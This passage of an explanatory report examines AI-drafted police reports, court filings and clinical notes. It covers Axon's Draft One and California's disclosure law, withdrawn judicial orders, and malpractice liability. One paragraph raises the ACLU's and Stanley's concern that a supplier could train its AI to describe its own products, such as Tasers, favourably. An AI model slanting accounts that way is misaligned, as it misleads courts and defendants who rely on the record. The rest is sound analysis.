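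Axon chose not to save the AI drafts. Its product manager told a police audience that the company did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for police customers and prosecutors, who may have to hand relevant material to the defence. Another Axon representative argued that an officer using a word processor does not save every draft either. The comparison fails because the officer is not the only author of an AI draft. The system may have transcribed the recording incorrectly, and the officer's edits are the only evidence that anyone noticed.

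Departments also had trouble finding out which reports involved AI. Lafayette told EFF it could not produce a list. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida could search for its reports because it printed a plain-text disclosure on each one. A search for the words "draft one" found more than 3,000 reports from about four months. Axon also tracked which reports used its product, and exported the list for a Colorado department that had received a records request.

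### Draft One after the law took effect

SB 524 forced Axon to change Draft One. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), revised in May, describes a setting, scheduled for December 2025, that keeps the original AI draft. The setting is off by default, so a California department has to turn it on. It saves the draft as the officer first saw it, which is all the state requires, but none of the edited versions.

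A department could still break the law by accident. One Axon option deletes each draft when the department deletes the footage it was based on. If the department keeps reports longer than footage, the draft will be deleted too early, and Axon warns such departments not to use the option. Removing part of a narrative under a partial sealing order also deletes the whole original draft unless someone downloads it first.

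Supervisors can now run a department-wide report on Draft One use, a feature EFF could not find in the 2025 manuals. The audit trail records the user, the footage, the type of incident and the level of charge, so it would show if the software blocked an officer from drafting a felony report and the officer then relabelled the incident as a misdemeanour and tried again.

By default, Draft One will not draft reports about felonies or arrests, though departments can lift both restrictions. The guide describes several other safeguards, most of them optional.

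| Safeguard | How it works | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholders | The officer must fill in or remove gaps the AI has marked | The AI marks only the gaps it recognises |
| Planted errors | The software adds absurd sentences and blocks the report until the officer removes them | Spotting them does not require knowing what happened |
| Minimum edits | The officer must change 10% to 40% of the words | Moving words around counts as a change |
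| Signed acknowledgement | The officer types their name under a statement | They can copy up to half the draft, in small pieces, without signing |

One of Axon's examples of a planted error describes a spy network of "highly trained squirrels". An officer who deletes that sentence has at least glanced at the page, but may still miss that the draft gives the wrong street. A minimum amount of editing is a poor test of whether officers have checked a draft, as it is for doctors.

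The default acknowledgement also falls short of California's wording. The officer declares that the report is an accurate account of "my recollection", but section 13663 requires the officer to verify that the facts are true and correct. Departments can write their own statement, and California departments should do so. Departments should also check who can see the footage. In Axon's system, newly created user roles can read transcripts and generate drafts but cannot play the video unless an administrator allows it. An officer in such a role could check the draft only against the transcript, which is also AI output.

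Fresno's police were among the first in California to use Draft One. In October 2025 they told KVPR that they already printed a disclosure on the first page and would extend it to every page. They also said they were working with Axon on keeping first drafts. Nobody appears to have published a check of how well California departments have complied since January.

### Whether AI reports are faster or better

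In the best test of Axon's Draft One, a preregistered randomised trial, Ian Adams and colleagues found that the software did not make officers write faster (*No Man's Hand*, 2024), although Axon says it saves them a great deal of time. Anchorage's police reached a similar conclusion after a three-month trial and did not keep the software, according to Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department* (2025). EFF reports that the deputy chief explained that a draft made from audio misses whatever an officer saw but did not mention.

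Officers can have a different impression. In *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025), a test of another system, they estimated that it saved them 22 minutes a report, or 42% of their usual writing time. According to the ACLU, a civil liberties group, a study of a third tool found that it added 18.5 minutes per incident. As with doctors, some of the time officers save on typing may go into checking the draft.

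Adams also co-wrote a study of report quality, which the ACLU describes. Ninety-two experienced police supervisors rated 80 reports, 20 of them drafted with Draft One, without being told which. When asked to guess, they did no better than a coin flip. They rated the two groups about equally overall but scored the AI-assisted reports lower for accuracy, a difference equivalent to moving a report from the 50th to the 36th percentile. They approved both groups at the same rate.

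The accuracy result should be replicated. The supervisors gave five kinds of rating, and if these were independent, chance alone would produce at least one difference this large about one time in six. The supervisors also rated how accurate the reports seemed, rather than checking them against the footage. The identical approval rates are still worrying, because a supervisor's review is often the last check before a report reaches a prosecutor.

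Absurd errors in AI-written police reports are easier to spot than plausible ones, such as a wrong name or an invented admission. Techdirt has covered a case in Heber City, Utah, in which an AI-written report stated that an officer had turned into a frog. The microphone had picked up a children's film playing in the background.

The ACLU raises two further objections. Reading a fluent draft may alter an officer's memory of the event, and keeping the draft does not undo that. The supplier may also have an interest in how the report describes the event. Stanley (2026), in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, warns that companies could train their AI to make their own products look good. This is a concern when Axon's software describes an officer's use of a Taser, which Axon also makes. Stanley does not allege that Axon has done this.

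### Prosecutors who refused AI reports

In late 2024, the prosecutor's office for King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police that it would not accept narratives written with AI. It had seen an "otherwise excellent" report that mentioned an officer who was never at the scene, according to Route Fifty's *Slow approach to law enforcement AI could combat errors and bias* (2025). The office said it hoped to rely on reports written with AI once the technology improved.

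A refusal like this protects cases in one county without a new law. It is hard to enforce, though, because if experienced supervisors cannot recognise AI-assisted reports, prosecutors probably can't either. King County therefore depends on officers admitting what they used. Other prosecutors have taken milder steps than a ban. Before the state required disclosure, the district attorney in Santa Clara County, California, asked police to disclose their use of Draft One, and the Wayne County prosecutor in Michigan has urged caution.

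### Lawyers' filings

US federal courts already had a rule that covers AI mistakes in filings. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who files a document certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its legal and factual claims. In the 2023 case Mata v. Avianca, a New York federal judge applied this rule when fining two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented.

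Some judges have required certificates about AI use in court filings. In May 2023, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that they would not draft filings with generative AI or that a person would check any AI text against printed law reports or a traditional legal database. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, proposed a similar certificate later that year but dropped the idea in 2024. Rule 11 already made lawyers responsible for their citations, and lawyers can easily overlook certificate requirements that differ from court to court.

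Canada's Federal Court, in a notice updated in May 2024, requires a declaration in the first paragraph of any document that contains AI-generated content. The court promised not to hold the declaration itself against anyone, which partly answers the objection that such labels stigmatise the people who use them.

The Supreme Court of New South Wales, Australia, has a stricter rule for evidence. Since February 2025, its practice note has barred people from using generative AI to write affidavits and witness statements, and each document must state that AI was not used to write it. The court wants witnesses to say what they know in their own words. A police report is also a witness's account, so the same reasoning would rule out Draft One. California instead allows the AI draft and relies on the officer's signature to make it the officer's own account.

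### Two withdrawn court orders

Rule 11 does not apply to judges. In July 2025, two US federal judges withdrew orders after lawyers in the cases pointed out serious errors. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, had misquoted earlier cases and misstated their outcomes in an opinion in a shareholder lawsuit. Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, had temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programmes in schools with an order that misquoted the law and named people who were not parties to the case.

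Senator Chuck Grassley released letters that October in which both judges explained what had happened. A law student interning for Neals had used ChatGPT for research, against office policy. A law clerk for Wingate had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Each judge said the text went out before the usual checks.

The signature failed here because the normal review never took place, which is a simpler reason than automation bias. To fix this, Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft and staff to attach printed copies of the cases it cites. Anyone who has to print a case will find out if it does not exist. Neals put his ban on AI research and drafting into a written policy, which is easier to introduce but depends on staff obeying it.

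The Mississippi court also removed the faulty order from its public docket when it issued the corrected one, and Grassley asked Wingate why. A clinic that amends a note has to leave the original traceable because someone may have relied on it. That reason applies at least as strongly to a court order, which people must obey as soon as a judge issues it.

### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

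In July 2025, Australia's employment department published a report by the consulting firm Deloitte on the system that automatically penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited research that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment.

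A corrected version published in October dropped the false references and disclosed that Deloitte had used a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Deloitte repaid the last instalment of its fee. The department said the report's findings and recommendations had not changed, but Rudge argued that readers could not trust recommendations built on an undisclosed and faulty method.

The department may be right that the conclusions stand, since consultants can reach a sound view and then support it with careless citations. But it had no record of which parts of the analysis Deloitte's staff had done themselves. If the contract had required the firm to disclose AI use on delivery and keep its first drafts, the department could have investigated. An AI label alone would not have exposed the invented quotation, which Rudge found by knowing the subject and looking up the sources.

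### What archives require

National archives decide which government papers officials must keep, and their rules for drafts are older than generative AI. Under the US National Archives' regulations, a working draft counts as a federal record if officials circulated it for purposes such as comment or approval and it contains unique information that helps explain a decision. An agency can usually discard other drafts once the final version exists.

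When AI writes drafts, this test protects the wrong ones. Suppose an official asks an AI system for a letter refusing someone a benefit and sends the text unchanged. The draft is the only sign that AI wrote the reasons for the refusal, but the official could discard it because no colleague saw it and it adds nothing to the final letter. If three colleagues had argued over the draft in the margins, the agency would have to keep it, even though people had clearly thought about the decision.

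The National Archives of Australia treats information that AI systems create in government work as official records, subject to the same law as other records. It also expects agencies to document their AI systems well enough to explain the decisions those systems support. This approach is a better starting point for the benefit letter because it covers the prompt and the system as well as the text. Agencies still have to decide how much of this material to keep and for how long.

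### Why the rules differ

The institutions differ most in what they do with the AI's first draft.

| Record | AI label | What the signer certifies | AI's first draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| California police report | Required | They reviewed it and the facts are true | Kept as long as the report |
| Utah police report | Required | They checked it for accuracy | SB 180 does not require keeping it |
| US federal court filing | Depends on the judge | They made a reasonable inquiry | No general duty to keep it |
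| New South Wales affidavit | Must state that AI was not used | The facts, under oath | AI drafting barred |
| US federal agency document | Varies | Varies | Kept if circulated and informative |
| US clinical note | Rarely required | They accept responsibility | No general duty to keep it |

One reason is that a defence lawyer is paid to find mistakes in a police report and can use a label or a first draft to do so, while most readers of a clinical note are colleagues who want to trust it and have little time. But according to Ferguson, more than 95% of US criminal cases end in plea bargains, so in most of them nobody will question the officer about the report in court. Keeping the draft therefore matters most if defence lawyers can get it before their clients decide whether to plead guilty.

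Court filings need less of this record-keeping because anyone can look up a citation. The opposing side can expose an invented case in minutes without seeing a draft, and US law generally shields lawyers' drafts from their opponents to protect confidential strategy. No public database can confirm what a suspect said at the roadside or what a patient said about penicillin, so the recording and the first draft are much more important for police reports and medical records.

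Cost and privacy explain less of the difference. Police already keep body camera footage as evidence, and clinics have good reasons to delete recordings of intimate conversations, but a first draft is only a page or two of text in either setting. Axon avoided keeping drafts so that its customers wouldn't have to disclose them, and clinics delete transcripts partly because they fear malpractice claims. California's legislature passed a bill sponsored by the state's public defenders that requires police to keep first drafts, but it has left clinics free to delete transcripts.

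California's signature rule is the part that clinics should be most reluctant to copy, because it makes officers vouch for every fact, even those they couldn't check. The doctor in the penicillin example could have signed the same sentence after the same 40 seconds, formally declaring the false allergy line true, much as signers did with the unread foreclosure affidavits. Judge Starr's certificate and Judge Wingate's requirement for printed cases involve narrower promises, but each specifies a check that someone can perform.

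## Who is liable when a signed record is wrong

Suppose the second doctor in the penicillin example trusts the allergy list and the note, and prescribes amoxicillin, a type of penicillin. The patient has a severe allergic reaction, survives with brain damage and sues. Assume a court values her losses at $1 million.

### What the patient has to prove

Unutzer's *Malpractice Risks Associated with AI Generated Clinical Notes* applies the four elements of most US malpractice claims to AI scribes. The patient must show that the doctor owed her a duty of care, that the doctor breached it, that the breach caused an injury, and that the law awards damages for that injury. She must show that each is more likely than not.

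The duty is easy to establish. Unutzer reports that courts across the United States have held that doctors must keep competent records, and that leaving out clinically relevant information can breach that duty. The first doctor heard the patient mention penicillin but signed a note recording no allergies. The law compares her with reasonably careful colleagues, so she could argue that many good doctors sign quickly. But a jury can see for itself that nobody can read 400 words carefully in 40 seconds.

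The first doctor's lawyer has more to argue on causation. The patient must show that a correct record would have changed the prescription. It probably would have, since the second doctor looked in two places before prescribing. The first doctor will say that her colleague should have asked the patient. That argument may make the second doctor a defendant too, but it probably won't free the first from liability, because she could foresee that colleagues would rely on the chart.

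Unutzer considers the risk from any single note low, because the AI must make a serious error, the doctor must miss it, and the error must harm the patient. The overall risk rises with the number of notes, and is higher in places where patients rarely see the same doctor twice.

### Claims against the clinic and the supplier

If the first doctor is an employee, the clinic usually has to pay for her negligence even if its managers did nothing wrong. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. It often doesn't extend to doctors who work as independent contractors.

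The clinic can also be negligent itself, because it chose the AI scribe and switched on the agent. Foley & Lardner expect liability to depend often on whether an organisation clearly defined the tool's role and required meaningful human review before relying on its output. They recommend a trial in a lower-risk setting and a documented rollout, so that the organisation can later show it took care. The patient's case against the clinic is strongest on the allergy list, because the clinic required a signature for the visit note but let the agent write "no known allergies" into the list without any review.

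She could also sue the supplier for negligence or for selling a defective product. US courts have disagreed about whether software is a product in this sense. The supplier will also argue that it sold a drafting tool and told doctors to check the drafts. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama wrongful-death case in which a similar argument worked. The developer of software that screened for heart abnormalities escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

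Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. That is hard to reconcile with the Alabama result, and a company's responsibility may depend on how much the human user actually decided. The supplier of the list-keeping agent would have more trouble making the Alabama argument than the supplier of the scribe, because no doctor decided anything about the agent's entry.

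### How contracts move the loss

Supplier contracts typically limit the supplier's liability for documentation errors, which leaves the medical practice with the loss (Shryock, 2026, *Your AI scribe is saving you time*).

A liability cap limits what the clinic can recover from the supplier. Suppose the clinic pays $30,000 a year for its AI scribe and the contract caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees. The clinic pays the patient $1 million and then proves that the supplier was half to blame. The clinic could otherwise seek $500,000 from the supplier, but the cap limits it to $30,000. The cap does not bind the patient, who never agreed to it.

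An indemnity clause is a promise by one side to cover the other's losses. If the clinic has promised to cover claims arising from its use of the software and the patient wins $500,000 from the supplier, the supplier could demand that money from the clinic. Many malpractice policies exclude liability that a doctor took on only by contract, so the clinic's insurance might not cover the payment.

In October 2026, the AMA singled out these indemnity clauses in a liability framework (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). An opinion piece on KevinMD (2026) calls for suppliers to offer clinicians "real indemnification" instead. A large hospital group may be able to negotiate that. A two-doctor practice will usually have to accept the standard terms, though it can compare the caps before choosing a product.

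Even a generous promise depends on the supplier being able to pay. Sarah Matt, a doctor quoted by Shryock, imagines a malpractice case two years after a visit, when the software company may have closed but the doctor's signature is still on the chart.

### No public ruling so far

No court appears to have published a malpractice ruling on an AI scribe's note by early December 2026. In September, Brady (2026) reported in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* that there were no public malpractice cases of this kind. Bill Satterwhite, a doctor and lawyer, cautioned that this "doesn't mean there are zero". Most malpractice cases settle privately, and the rest can take years. The known lawsuits over AI scribes, against Sharp HealthCare, Sutter Health and MemorialCare, concern consent to recording.

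Lawyers therefore have to reason from older law. Shryock reports that many apply the "captain of the ship" doctrine, under which the doctor in charge is responsible for errors she could have caught. They treat her electronic signature as a statement that she reviewed the note, but they increasingly regard a one-click "note reviewed" button as weak evidence of a real review. Her click could therefore make her responsible for the note without helping her prove that she read it.

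### How jurors judge a doctor who overrules AI

Researchers have given members of the public invented cases to test how juries might react. The most useful experiments concern radiologists, whose records often show both what the AI found and what the doctor decided.

Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 1,334 people, published in *NEJM AI*. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the design and the figures. Of the participants, 652 read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed, and 682 read about one who missed a cancer. Within each group, the researchers randomly varied what participants learned about AI. Some versions involved no AI, some said the AI had also missed the abnormality, and others said the AI had found it. Some participants also learned how often the AI was wrong. Participants then said whether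 the radiologist had met the duty of care, and the researchers counted a "no" as siding with the patient.

| What participants read | Sided with patient, brain bleed | Sided with patient, cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its "normal" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

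The share of jurors who sided against a radiologist who missed a bleed was 16.6 percentage points higher when AI had found the bleed than when the radiologist had worked without AI. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), the researchers call this an "AI penalty". When the AI had also missed the bleed, the radiologist's 6-point advantage over one who had worked without AI could easily be due to chance.

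Telling jurors the error rates helped the radiologist considerably in the brain bleed case. The effect was smaller in the cancer case and, with only about 136 people per group, could be due to chance. Jurors may also have misinterpreted the false alarms. If half of the AI's alarms are false, a patient with an alarm still has a 50% chance of a bleed, which is a good reason to look again.

In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the same team then tested whether a radiologist's way of working affects whether people side with the patient. The 282 participants each read one of two versions of a case. In both, the radiologist dismissed a correct AI alarm and missed a bleed, and the patient then received a blood-thinning drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. When the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result already available,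 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and again with it.

AJMC (2026) notes that the experiment cannot predict real verdicts. Real jurors also hear expert witnesses and deliberate. AJMC also notes that nobody knows whether a second reading helps when the AI misses the abnormality too.

Studies of treatment decisions show a related pattern. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge doctors who accepted or rejected an AI system's advice. The patient was harmed in every version. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 1,202 Americans and extended it to 1,358 members of the German public and 248 German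 doctors. The doctors stood in for the independent, court-appointed medical experts who largely determine whether a doctor was negligent in German cases.

Participants read about a cancer patient harmed by a chemotherapy dose and rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7. When the AI recommended the standard dose, Americans gave 5.45 to a doctor who accepted the advice and 4.74 to one who rejected it. German doctors gave 6.03 and 5.31, respectively. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, accepting and rejecting it received similar ratings in all three groups. The data are from 2023 and 2024, and opinions of AI may have changed since.

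### What this means for a signed note

No published experiment appears to have shown mock jurors an AI-drafted note. The doctor in the penicillin example agreed with the AI, so the closest comparison is the radiologist whose AI also missed the bleed. On that evidence, arguing that the AI made the same mistake would not help her much.

Published error rates helped the radiologists, perhaps by reminding jurors that even good systems fail. They could hurt a doctor who accepted a faulty draft, because a figure such as the 5.3% of drafts at UC Davis that had a serious error would be evidence that she had good reason to check.

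Her legal position would be worst if she had ignored a warning. Suppose the software had highlighted "no known allergies" because it found nothing in the transcript to support that line, and the log shows that she dismissed the warning after one second. Jurors might well punish her for that, as they punished the radiologist who overruled a correct alarm.

The same records can protect a careful doctor. Suppose the patient mumbles something about penicillin, which the microphone picks up but the doctor misses. The doctor asks about allergies, hears "none", and types that answer before the draft appears. The log shows that she then spent four minutes on the draft and replayed the part about medicines. The note is as wrong as the one in the original example, but she has good evidence that she took reasonable care. Typing her own answer first also resembles the radiologist's first reading without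 AI, which jurors viewed favorably.

Doctors who understand this may start accepting every AI warning to protect themselves. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology experiments, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that patients face unnecessary tests and anxiety as a result. The equivalent with AI scribes would be doctors afraid to remove doubtful allergies from charts, so that patients get a second-best antibiotic.

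### Overstated notes and the False Claims Act

A wrong note can cost a clinic money even if no patient is harmed. If the clinic bills Medicare for an examination that appears in the AI scribe's note but never took place, it may have violated the False Claims Act.

The law firm Parsons Behle stresses that the government does not have to prove intentional fraud, because "reckless disregard" for the truth is enough. In a 2023 case against the supermarket company SuperValu, the US Supreme Court held that the test is what the defendant actually knew and believed. It described recklessness as being conscious of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that a claim is false and submitting it anyway. Signing one note in a hurry is unlikely to meet that standard, but a clinic could easily meet it if its own audits keep finding records of examinations that never happened and it continues to bill from unread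 notes.

A court can award three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim, which in 2025 was at least $14,308. Suppose a clinic overcharges by $50 on each of 200 visits. Tripling the $10,000 loss gives $30,000, but the minimum penalties add about $2.9 million. Most cases settle for far less than the maximum. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds, so a billing clerk who notices that a telephone clinic keeps charging for abdominal examinations has a strong motive to report it.

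Parsons Behle adds that a provider cannot escape liability by blaming the AI, since the Department of Justice holds providers accountable for their own records. An honest mistake is not fraud, but the clinic still has to return the money. Knowingly keeping a Medicare overpayment past the deadline, generally 60 days after identifying it, can itself violate the Act. Clinics that audit their notes therefore have to be ready to repay any overpayments they find, which may be one reason some avoid audits.

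### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, will make it easier for European patients to claim compensation from the supplier. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product, including AI software that runs on the supplier's servers. An injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and a causal link, but not that anyone was careless.

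The directive deals with several of the obstacles described above. A supplier cannot use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to the injured person. Its liability to her also stays the same if someone else, such as a doctor who failed to check, contributed to the harm. The supplier can still try to recover part of the compensation from the clinic afterwards.

Evidence also becomes easier to get. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence it holds, with protection for trade secrets. If the supplier refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the supplier proves otherwise. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

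If the penicillin patient lived in Germany, she could ask for the first draft, the prompt and the agent's log. She would still have to argue that the product was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, given its reasonably foreseeable use. The supplier would say that everyone knows AI drafts contain errors and that its instructions required a check. She could answer that busy doctors skimming fluent drafts is a highly foreseeable use. Her claim about the agent would be simpler, because the supplier designed it to act without a check.

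The new rules have gaps. The duty to disclose covers only evidence the supplier still has, so routine deletion could leave the patient with no evidence to request. Software on the market before the cut-off generally stays under the 1985 directive, which did not clearly cover software. A substantial later update may bring it under the new directive. The doctor's care is a service, so national negligence law still governs claims against her.

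### What insurers advise

Malpractice insurers pay many of these claims, and their advice puts the burden on the doctor. COPIC's *AI in Healthcare* (2025) tells doctors to review all AI output before it reaches a patient or enters the record. It recommends asking patients for verbal consent to recording, even where the law doesn't require it, and noting their answer at the time. It also advises against automatic disclaimers about AI errors, partly because they suggest that the doctor never fully reviewed the chart.

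The Texas insurer TMLT gives more practical advice in *Using AI medical scribes* (2025). It recommends that doctors set aside time each day to review drafts, and add a dated amendment if they find an error after signing. It also suggests turning on any feature that asks the doctor to confirm medicines, doses and allergies. TMLT warns that errors traced to an AI scribe's diagnostic suggestions may be hard to defend, particularly if the note doesn't show which ideas came from the AI. It cites the Federation of State Medical Boards, which holds doctors fully responsible for their records however they produce them and discourages automatic signatures.

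Doctors in Canada and Britain often turn to defence bodies, membership organisations that advise and represent them in legal disputes. The Canadian Medical Protective Association has published answers to common questions about AI scribes since 2023. Its basic position is that the doctor remains responsible for the accuracy of the record.

This is sound advice for an individual doctor, who cannot change the law or rewrite the supplier's contract. But it is a weak way to protect patients, because most of it tells doctors to do something they demonstrably do badly. TMLT's prompts for allergies and doses are the best part, since a clinic can build them into the software and they don't rely on every doctor staying alert all day.

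### Whether the signer should answer

The traditional view is that the signer should answer for the note because she was in the room, whereas the supplier has never met the patient and the clinic's managers did not hear the conversation. If several companies shared responsibility, each could assume that another had checked. Matt accepts that many clinicians had no say in adopting the software, but she tells Shryock that "they still signed it, and so it's still their responsibility".

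Critics reply that a signature can formally put a person in charge without giving her real control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system and the company behind it. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots lost control. Much of the public blame fell on them, though automation had left them little practice at flying by hand at that altitude.

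Doctors who use AI scribes have a similar problem. In Shryock's article, Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, asks whether anyone would be fully attentive to note 50 after 49 perfect ones, and answers, "If I'm human, the answer is no." Missed errors are therefore predictable, but a rule that blames each doctor for them treats them as personal failings.

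This defence is weak for the first doctor in the penicillin example, since she could have caught the false line by reading it. It would be much stronger if the AI had instead left out a second allergy and she had read the whole draft the next morning, because few doctors would have caught the omission. Blaming her in that case would do little to prevent similar errors, whereas a prompt in the software might.

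It would therefore be fairer to hold the signer liable only for errors she had a realistic chance of catching than for every error in the record. That requires evidence of how long she had to review the record, what the software showed her and how often her colleagues miss the same error. But a court would then have to examine the clinic's workload and the software's design in every case, which would be much more expensive than applying a simple rule that the signer is always liable.

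### Proposals for sharing the loss

In November 2026 the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when AI they used as intended injures a patient, Bettelheim reports. Under its proposal, AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance. Hospitals and others that require doctors to use a particular product would be responsible for harmful errors it causes. In an earlier brief, the AMA argued that doctors should not have to safeguard patients against harm from AI when they do not control much of its development and deployment, according to Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*.

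The other parties also want someone else to bear the burden. Hospitals generally want developers to monitor how their systems perform, because hospitals cannot inspect how the systems work. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, is urging the US regulator not to impose monitoring duties that ignore a product's actual risk.

The AMA's liability shield might not cover the first doctor, since the intended use of an AI scribe includes reading the draft. It suits the second doctor better, because she relied on an allergy entry without knowing that an agent had copied it from an unread note. Her case resembles the AMA's example of an AI recommendation based on outdated information that the doctor has no means of verifying, although she could have asked the patient about the allergy.

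The AMA also argues that fear of liability makes doctors hesitate to adopt AI. That is plausible for diagnostic tools, but AI scribes have spread quickly under the existing rules.

Courts in many US states can already divide damages by fault. Suppose a jury awards a patient $1 million and assigns 40% of the fault to the clinic, 30% to the first doctor, 20% to the supplier and 10% to the second doctor. To get this result, the patient has to prove what each of them did wrong. If each defendant owes only its own share and the supplier has gone out of business, she loses $200,000. Some states let her collect the full amount from one defendant, who then has to pursue the others for their shares. An indemnity clause could still make the clinic pay the supplier's $200,000, even though the jury assigned that share to the supplier.

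Enterprise liability would make one organisation pay for everything that goes wrong in its care. Kenneth Abraham and Paul Weiler proposed this for US hospitals in 1994. In a related proposal, David Vladeck (2014) suggested that the companies behind a driverless car share liability as a "common enterprise", so that an injured person would not have to prove whose component failed.

| Approach | Who pays the penicillin patient | Main problem in this case |
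|---|---|---|
| Signer answers for the note | The first doctor or her insurer | Nobody signed the agent's entry |
| AMA's proposal | The supplier, or the clinic if it required the tool | The first doctor may not have used the scribe as intended |
| Shares by fault | All four, in proportion | Costly to prove, and one may be unable to pay |
| Enterprise liability | The clinic | The second doctor may work somewhere else |
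| Common enterprise | The clinic and the supplier together | A supplier may leave the market or raise its prices |

Enterprise liability suits the penicillin case best. The patient would not have to prove whether the speech recognition, the language model, the doctor or the agent caused the error. The clinic decided how many patients the doctor saw, whether the software asked her about allergies, and what the agent could write without approval. Unlike the doctor, the clinic could also bargain with the supplier. Having to pay for every such injury would give it a direct financial reason to fix those things.

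Enterprise liability also has drawbacks. It would not help a doctor who practises alone, because she is the enterprise. If the second doctor works at another hospital, the two institutions will argue over which of them caused the injury. Small clinics would also pay for faults in models they cannot inspect, unless the law let them recover the money from suppliers regardless of any liability cap.

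Some people worry that doctors would stop checking if the clinic always paid, and enterprise liability would remove some of the pressure to check. In the United States, a malpractice payment on behalf of a named doctor is recorded in the National Practitioner Data Bank, which hospitals consult before they let a doctor practise there, but a payment made only for the institution generally is not. The first doctor could still lose her job for signing unread notes, and a state medical board could discipline her, using the same 40-second log entry as evidence.
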